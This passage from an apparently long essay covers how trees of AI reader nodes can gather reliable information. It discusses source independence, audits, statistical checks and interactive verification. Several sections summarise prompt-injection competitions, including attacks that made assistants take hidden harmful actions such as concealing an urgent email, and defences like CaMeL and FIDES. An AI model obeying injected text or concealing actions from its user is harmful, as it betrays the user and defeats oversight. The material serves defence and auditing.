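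The tree could try to recover this understanding from books, recordings or outside experts, but the critic saw the same problem there. Experts may be corrupted by hostile material if they read it in large pieces, but can't use most of what they know if they read it in small ones. The critic saw no clear way for the tree to gain this understanding safely.

This is a good objection to using small pieces for everything. A more practical tree might let its nodes read long passages from trusted sources and only fragments from unknown websites. Splitting text would then do less harm, but the tree would need to know which sources to trust. It would also rely on those sources more, because it would have to look up every skill that splitting removes.

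### Many readers of one page

A tree has many nodes, so several of them can check each fact and take a majority vote. This works well when their errors are independent, as with the three fresh searches for a recall notice. If five nodes answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.9 per cent of the time. But if all five copy their answer from one page that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority is also wrong 10 per cent of the time.

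Usually both kinds of error are present, and adding readers corrects only the misreadings. Suppose the page is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and each reader independently misreads it 5 per cent of the time. One reader gives the wrong answer 9.5 per cent of the time, and a majority of five does so 5.1 per cent of the time. A million readers would only bring that down to 5 per cent, the page's own error rate.

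So a tree should count original sources instead of pages. Ten news sites that rewrote the same press release are one source, and a node can discover this only by asking where each site got its information. Christiano's example of the ten saboteurs also involves shared error, but the shared source is the person's own mind. Using different people or AI models as readers should help, but they may share weaknesses too.

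Distillation can spread a brief mistake and make it last. If a bad page misleads the team while it is producing training data, X may learn the wrong answer and give it to every node that asks. X could keep giving that answer even if the manufacturer corrects the page the next day.

### Asking whether a source is reliable

A node that doubts the manufacturer's page can ask the tree whether the manufacturer is reliable. To answer, other nodes need facts such as how often the manufacturer's past statements proved correct. Those facts come from another source, perhaps a trade journal, and a careful node will ask whether that source is reliable too. More thinking doesn't end this regress, because each answer depends on something that somebody has to observe.

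The problem is worse when all the information comes through one channel. Suppose the nodes learn about the tablets only from one search engine. If it consistently favoured the manufacturer's version and returned reassuring reviews of its own accuracy, the nodes could not detect the bias from its results.

The usual way out is to make a measurement that doesn't depend on the source. Suppose two laboratories use different methods to identify which of 21 substances has contaminated the batch. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise names one of the 20 wrong substances at random. The probability that both name the right one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. The probability that they name the same wrong one is

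0.1 × 0.1 / 20 = 0.0005

or 0.05 per cent. When the laboratories agree, the odds that they are right are therefore 1,620 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for one laboratory alone. The nodes don't need to establish beforehand that either laboratory is perfect.

Track records also help. Suppose good sources are right 99 per cent of the time and careless ones 80 per cent of the time. If a regulator's last 50 recall notices all proved correct, the record favours "good" over "careless" by

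(0.99 / 0.80)⁵⁰ ≈ 42,000

to 1. Few people would go on asking whether the regulator was careless.

These checks may not be enough, because whether sources are independent is itself an empirical question. If both laboratories bought a faulty chemical from the same supplier, they could easily agree on the wrong substance. A good record is also little evidence that a source will stay honest when it has something important to lie about, as with the theorem prover that earns trust in order to exploit it later. Even an honest record can become irrelevant if a website changes hands, or if somebody who is right about recalls starts writing about side effects.

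In the discussion of translation, the critic asked how a tree would recover if the whole field of linguistics were wrong about some technique. Asking more nodes, or rerunning them with different random choices, would repeat the mistake. Another participant suggested that a customer's complaint about a bad translation could reveal it, and that the nodes could then trace the wrong word back to whoever produced it. But if the nodes had weighed two meanings of an ambiguous sentence in two large branches of the tree, the critic couldn't see how they would find the faulty part. Human programmers can look at an intermediate result and sense that it is wrong, but these nodes have lost much of that ability.

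These objections are correct, but a tree doesn't need that much certainty. Christiano judged a system's security by how hard it is to attack, and we can similarly judge evidence by how much somebody would have to fake. A manufacturer can edit its own website in a minute. Getting two laboratories, a regulator and the patients' own notes to agree on a false story would be much harder. At some point, further checks take more effort than the remaining risk justifies. This approach doesn't catch honest mistakes that everyone shares, though random audits of the tree's answers may reveal some of them.

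### How often hostile text works

Steering text aimed at AI systems is usually called prompt injection, and several public competitions have measured how well it works. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and caused more than 62,000 violations of the models' rules. Attacks worked better when the text arrived in outside material than when the attacker addressed the model directly, with success rates of 29.8 and 7.8 per cent for breaches of confidentiality. With a selected set of strong attacks, ten tries were enough to make most models break nearly every rule in the test.

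In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues studied only attacks hidden in outside material. In 32 of their 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took a specified harmful action and then gave the user a reply that didn't reveal it. In one scenario, an assistant had to list a user's urgent emails. A successful attack made it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the list.

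The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Some types of attack worked in 21 of the scenarios and on models from several companies, so readers that use different models are less independent than one might hope.

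Even 0.5 per cent is a lot for a tree. If a thousand leaves each read a page containing a different attack, and each attack has that chance of working, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

Most web pages contain no attack. Participants also had advantages that real attackers usually lack, such as seeing the conversation so far and knowing exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. The results don't measure how often such attacks happen in practice.

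The models in these competitions are no longer the newest, and later ones may resist better. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers of the second competition have since repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026, with tasks meant to be as hard as the real work current models can do.

### Separating reading from deciding

Developers can train models to ignore hostile text or use other models to detect it, but neither method is guaranteed to work. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends assuming that some attacks will get through. Its main principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences.

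One of their designs closely resembles the tree of readers. To collect this month's invoices, the system has a separate model read each file and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether it is an invoice. Another part of the system emails the files marked "yes" to the accountants. A hostile file can trick the model reading it into marking it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system treats any other file.

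In another of their designs, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads the text and stores what it finds under a label, which the privileged model can pass on without seeing the contents, much as nodes in meta-execution pass pointers.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this further. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, which a separate interpreter runs. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before each tool use, it checks these records against a set of rules and allows or refuses the action. Without this check, hostile text might leave the plan alone but change a detail in it, such as the address on an email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that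 CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, while performing comparably on the tasks themselves.

Microsoft's FIDES also keeps untrusted data from the planning model, but lets that model query it in limited ways. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that has to create a calendar entry if any of three emails requests a meeting. An isolated model reads the emails and returns yes or no, so at most one bit from the emails can influence the plan. As with an oracle's yes-or-no replies, this limit restricts useful facts as much as attacks.

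On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. FIDES reduced the number to 21 by hiding data, and to none when it also enforced rules about which actions untrusted data could affect. The rules alone stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but kept it from finishing many legitimate tasks. Under the same rules, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than the ordinary agent with GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. With the rules switched off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced performance by 6.3 per cent.

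The overhead is higher when a system has to operate ordinary software by looking at the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Because the planning model never sees the screen, it has to plan in advance for every cookie notice or missing button. The average plan had 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallback steps that never ran. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planning model again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

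Foerster and colleagues report that the protected system kept up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance. For that figure, a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On the same 109 tasks, the first attempt succeeded only 28 per cent of the time.

These defences matter because live access lets a system affect the outside world as well as read about it, sometimes by accident. In a case Anthropic described in March 2026, online shops turned search queries into permanent pages. The defences are much weaker at protecting the accuracy of the system's information. In the study of computer use, misleading images on a web page couldn't add a step to the plan, but they could make the quarantined model misreport what was on the screen and so send the system down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. Having a second model check the first raised token use to 6.57 times that of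 an unprotected agent, and some attacks still succeeded.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in FIDES, where a hostile email could make the isolated model write an empty summary. A stricter rule could stop the system from sending that summary to anyone but could not supply the missing contents. This problem is more serious for a tree, whose main product is an answer. A quarantined node that reads the manufacturer's page can't order a test or send an email, but it can still report that the batch is clean.

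## Checking the answers against the world

To find out whether the batch really is clean, somebody has to test the tablets. Other things the tree claims to have learnt need similar checks. A hospital that used 100,000 leaves to read its notes could proceed as follows:

1. Before the tree starts, the hospital sets aside the notes of some patients, so that no node sees them.
2. Once the leaves have submitted their reports, an auditor picks some at random and rereads the pages behind them.
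3. The tree predicts what happened to the withheld patients, and the auditor scores the predictions.
4. A second laboratory repeats the measurements that matter most to the final answer, with a different method and different suppliers, so that it doesn't share the first one's errors.

The hospital should withhold all of a patient's notes together. If it withheld scattered pages, a node could often find the same facts on the patient's other pages.

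The reports also need to be definite enough to check. *Kosmos* (2025) describes an AI system that does scientific research. Experts marked a sample of the system's statements as supported, refuted or unsure. When an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict.

Predictions are easier to score if they are probabilities. Suppose the tree says that 20 per cent of patients who took tablets from the overheated batch got a rash, while the usual rate is 5 per cent. If 8 of 40 withheld patients who took them got a rash, the evidence favours the tree's figure over the usual one by

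(0.20 / 0.05)⁸ × (0.80 / 0.95)³² ≈ 270

to 1. This is strong evidence that the rate is higher, but it doesn't show that the tablets are the cause. The batch may have gone to a ward where patients were also taking another drug.

### What 300 random checks can find

If 1 per cent of the reports are false, each random check has a 99 per cent chance of missing them. The probability that 300 checks find at least one is

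1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

In general, if a share ρ of the reports is false, an auditor who accepts a probability α of finding none needs about log α / log(1 − ρ) checks:

| Share of reports that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses this calculation to plan checks on whether people still understand their organisation's research. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits every three months have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) applies the same formula to AI research agents.

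Checking 300 reports works about as well for a tree of 100 million reports as for one of 100,000. At forty minutes a report, the checks would take one person 200 hours. But if the auditor finds no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, so nearly 1,000 of the 100,000 reports could still be false.

Suppose instead that only one report is false, but the final answer depends on it. The auditor's 300 checks would have a 0.3 per cent chance (300/100,000) of including it. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the auditor would have to reread 95,000 reports, which would take about 63,000 hours. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) makes the same comparison for an audit that checks each item with a probability of 10 per cent. Such an audit finds at least one of fifty bad items more than 99 per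 cent of the time, but a single bad item only 10 per cent of the time.

Random audits therefore work best in what Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* calls low-stakes situations, where people care about a system's average behaviour over a long period and very little about any small number of decisions. Counting fevers across a hospital is a reasonable example, unlike deciding whether to give one batch of tablets to thousands of people.

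### Looking for the one report that matters

An auditor can do better by choosing which reports to check. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) considers an auditor who sees a confidence score for each decision and tries to limit the share of errors that escape review while reviewing as few decisions as possible. This helps if nodes tend to be unsure when they are wrong. A node that has read a convincing false web page may be very sure of its wrong answer, so some audits should still be random.

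The auditor can also start from the final answer and follow its pointers down. If the answer cites 20 reports, checking all 20 takes less than two working days. But the decisive mistake may be in a report that no node cited. If the leaf that read the pharmacist's memo wrote "nothing relevant", the nodes above had no reason to cite its report.

A rival with a reason to look for that memo could help. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) study a learner who has to choose the better of two models with help from two competing provers (parties that try to convince somebody of a claim), at least one of them honest. In the simplest version, the learner picks some test cases at random and asks both provers for the true result of each. If they disagree, the learner measures one disputed case and then accepts the rest of the results from whichever prover was right.

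This can greatly reduce the number of measurements the learner has to make. A learner working alone needs on the order of 10,000 measured cases to choose a model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the better one's. With two provers, the learner needs to check only one value. This helps a lot when each measurement means purifying a protein and imaging it with an electron microscope. The provers still have to make the other measurements, and a version that works for much smaller differences can require an impractical amount of work from them.

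The hospital could similarly have one tree argue that the batch is clean and another that it is contaminated. The second would have a reason to find the memo, which the hospital could then read. The guarantee requires one side to be honest, though Canetti and colleagues think such methods often still work when both sides are only trying to win. If both trees rely on the same faulty database, they may never disagree about the fact that matters.

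### Five thousand discoveries by chance

Some false findings would pass any audit of how the nodes read the notes. Suppose 100,000 nodes each test a different false idea about the rash, such as that it is more common in people born in March. Each node reports a discovery if a result at least as strong as its own would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. About 5,000 nodes will report one. None of them has made a mistake, so an auditor who repeats their calculations on the same notes will get the same results.

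Suppose that 100 of the ideas are true, and that a test detects a true one 80 per cent of the time. The nodes make 80 real discoveries and 4,995 false ones, so 98 per cent of their discoveries are false. They can retest the apparent discoveries on withheld patients or use a stricter threshold from the start. Dividing 5 per cent by 100,000 gives a threshold of 0.00005 per cent, which limits the chance of any false discovery in the whole tree to 5 per cent.

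The table compares these methods, assuming that the test results follow a bell curve:

| Method | True ideas accepted | False ideas accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 80 | 4,995 |
| A second test at 5%, on new patients | 64 | 250 |
| A third test at 5%, on more new patients | 51 | 12 |
| One test at 0.00005%, with the original number of patients | 1 | 0.05 |
| One test at 0.00005%, with three times as many patients | 43 | 0.05 |

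With the original data, the strict threshold rejects nearly all the true ideas along with the false ones. With three times as much data, it finds nearly as many true ideas as three separate tests do and almost never accepts a false one. Three separate tests may still be better if following up a false lead takes little effort.

Comparing results with random baselines is also useful. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three of the Kosmos system's hypotheses in radiation biology, with randomly chosen genes among the baselines. A finding about the gene CDO1 remained significant. A set of 12 genes had some predictive value, but not enough to count as a discovery. Without a baseline, a modest result like that could look impressive even if many other genes would predict about as well.

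### Using withheld data more than once

Withheld data lose their value if the nodes keep seeing how their ideas score on them and revising those ideas. After enough rounds, the nodes will have fitted their ideas to chance patterns in those patients' data too.

In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim (2026) consider a learner who asks k questions about averages in the data, each of which may depend on earlier answers. With the best known methods, the number of samples the learner needs grows roughly as √k. But if the learner publishes all the answers, somebody else can check them with a number of samples that grows only as log k. The checker's samples had no influence on which questions the learner asked, so the checker can test all the answers in one batch.

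The number of patients the checker needs grows far more slowly than the number of questions. By a standard, cautious formula, estimating one percentage to within one point, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 18,000 patients. Estimating a million percentages, with 95 per cent confidence that all the estimates are that accurate, takes about 88,000.

The checker can also come from another hospital. If the published answers pass the test on that hospital's patients, Ngo and Kim's guarantee applies to those patients, even if the learner studied a different group. If the two groups differ in ways that affect the answers, the checker should reject them.

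### Checking a rule without learning it again

A tree may also produce a rule that predicts who will get a rash. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked when somebody can check such a rule with less data than it takes to learn one. In their model, a prover offers a rule h to a verifier who doesn't trust the prover. The verifier can draw random cases from the population and exchange messages with the prover before accepting or rejecting h.

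Let L(h) be the probability that h gets a random case wrong, and let L(H) be the lowest error that any rule in some agreed class H can achieve. The verifier wants

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

where ε is a small allowance. An honest prover must be able to get such a rule accepted with high probability. A dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computing power, must have only a small probability of getting a worse rule accepted.

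Checking is easy if the verifier knows that some rule in the class is perfect. The verifier tests h on about 1/ε² random cases and sees how often it is wrong. Learning a rule takes about d/ε cases, where d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of cases that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For a fixed ε, the difference between the number of cases needed for learning and for checking grows without limit as d increases.

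Usually no rule is perfect. If h is wrong 15 per cent of the time, it might be the best rule available or a very poor one, so the verifier also needs evidence that no other rule does much better. Scientists face the same problem when they look for the best explanation of a pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a study that links playing the accordion to cancer. Accordion players may be older, so the verifier has to rule out explanations based on age.

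Such evidence can be easy to check. Suppose each rule in the class predicts a rash at or above some dose t, and the prover claims that every rule has an error rate of at least 10 per cent. The prover points out that 10 per cent of patients took less than 20 milligrams and got a rash, while another 10 per cent took more than 30 and didn't. A rule that is right about anyone in the first group must have t below 20, so it is wrong about everyone in the second. Every rule therefore gets at least one whole group wrong, and the verifier only has to estimate the sizes of the two groups.

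Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules with d separate thresholds. Learning such a rule takes on the order of d cases, but checking one takes only about √d. With 10,000 thresholds, that is roughly 10,000 cases to learn a rule and 100 to check one, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Their method may accept a rule with about twice the lowest possible error. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) removes that factor of two and still needs only about √d cases.

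Checking a rule doesn't always take fewer cases than learning it. In another class that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, every rule is wrong about exactly half of the possible kinds of case. The best rule is the one whose mistakes fall on the rarest kinds. To confirm that a rule is close to the best, the verifier has to find out which kinds are rare, which takes about as many cases as learning the rule would.

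### What the verifier still has to sample

Mutreja and Shafer show that the verifier needs at least about √d cases for any class, however helpful the prover is. The verifier has to tell labels that follow some rule from random labels. If every case is different, both look the same, because the class is flexible enough to fit any set of labels. The difference shows only when the same case comes up twice, with matching or conflicting labels. With 10,000 equally common kinds of case, the verifier needs about 120 draws for an even chance of a repeat, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the minimum as about √d/ε², so halving the allowance ε quadruples the number of cases needed.

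The number of samples the verifier needs also depends on the claim. Suppose a prover says that faulty tablets come equally often from each of k machines. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verification of Statistical Properties* why the verifier must trace at least about √k faulty tablets to their machines to check this. An honest prover would only describe an even spread, and the verifier could work out those replies alone, so the conversation can't replace the verifier's own samples.

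Canonne and colleagues show that a verifier can check the opposite claim, that the faults are far from evenly spread, with a fixed number of samples, however large k is. A guessing game illustrates how. Suppose all the faults come equally from 100 of 1,000 machines, and the prover knows which ones. The verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to name the machine that made a real faulty tablet or a machine chosen at random, then asks the prover which kind it named. If the prover answers "real" when the machine is one of the 100 and "random" otherwise, it will be right 95 per cent of the time, and will have a 98 per cent chance of getting at least 17 of 20 rounds right. If the faults were evenly spread, the prover could only guess, and would do that well about once in 800 attempts.

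When it is easy to look at cases but hard to find their true labels, the verifier can sometimes get most of the labels from the prover and check them by hiding some cases with known labels among the rest. Goldwasser and colleagues' simplest method needs 4 log(2/δ)/ε known labels, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With ε and δ both at 5 per cent, that is 296. If the prover mislabels more than 1.25 per cent of all the cases, the verifier has a more than 97 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong label among the 296. This works only if the prover can't tell which cases have known labels.

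A long list of possible causes needn't make checking harder. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) studies rules that depend on only k of n yes-or-no factors, when every combination of factors is equally likely. The number of cases the verifier needs depends on k but not on n. So checking a three-factor rule takes no more cases if the tree searched a million factors than if it searched a hundred. Hospital records don't contain every combination equally often, so this result doesn't apply to them directly.

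### New hospitals, new tablets and unrepeatable events

These guarantees apply only to the population the verifier can sample. If the withheld patients are all adults, a good score on them is weak evidence about children. It is even weaker evidence about a tablet with a new formula, or about how doctors will behave once they follow the tree's advice.

The hospital's managers could make the test harder by withholding all the notes from last year, or by asking other hospitals for theirs. But they should count hospitals instead of patients to learn how often a rule fails in a new hospital. If the rule works in ten hospitals chosen at random, it could still plausibly fail in up to a quarter of all hospitals, even if each of the ten had a million patients.

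Some facts can't be measured. Nobody can check what a model reports about its inaccessible information, though people can check its other answers and hope it is equally honest about the ones they can't check. Ordinary medical questions can pose the same problem. If a trial found that 20 of every 100 patients who took tablets from the batch got a rash, compared with 5 of every 100 who took clean ones, researchers still couldn't tell from it which of the 20 would have had a rash anyway.
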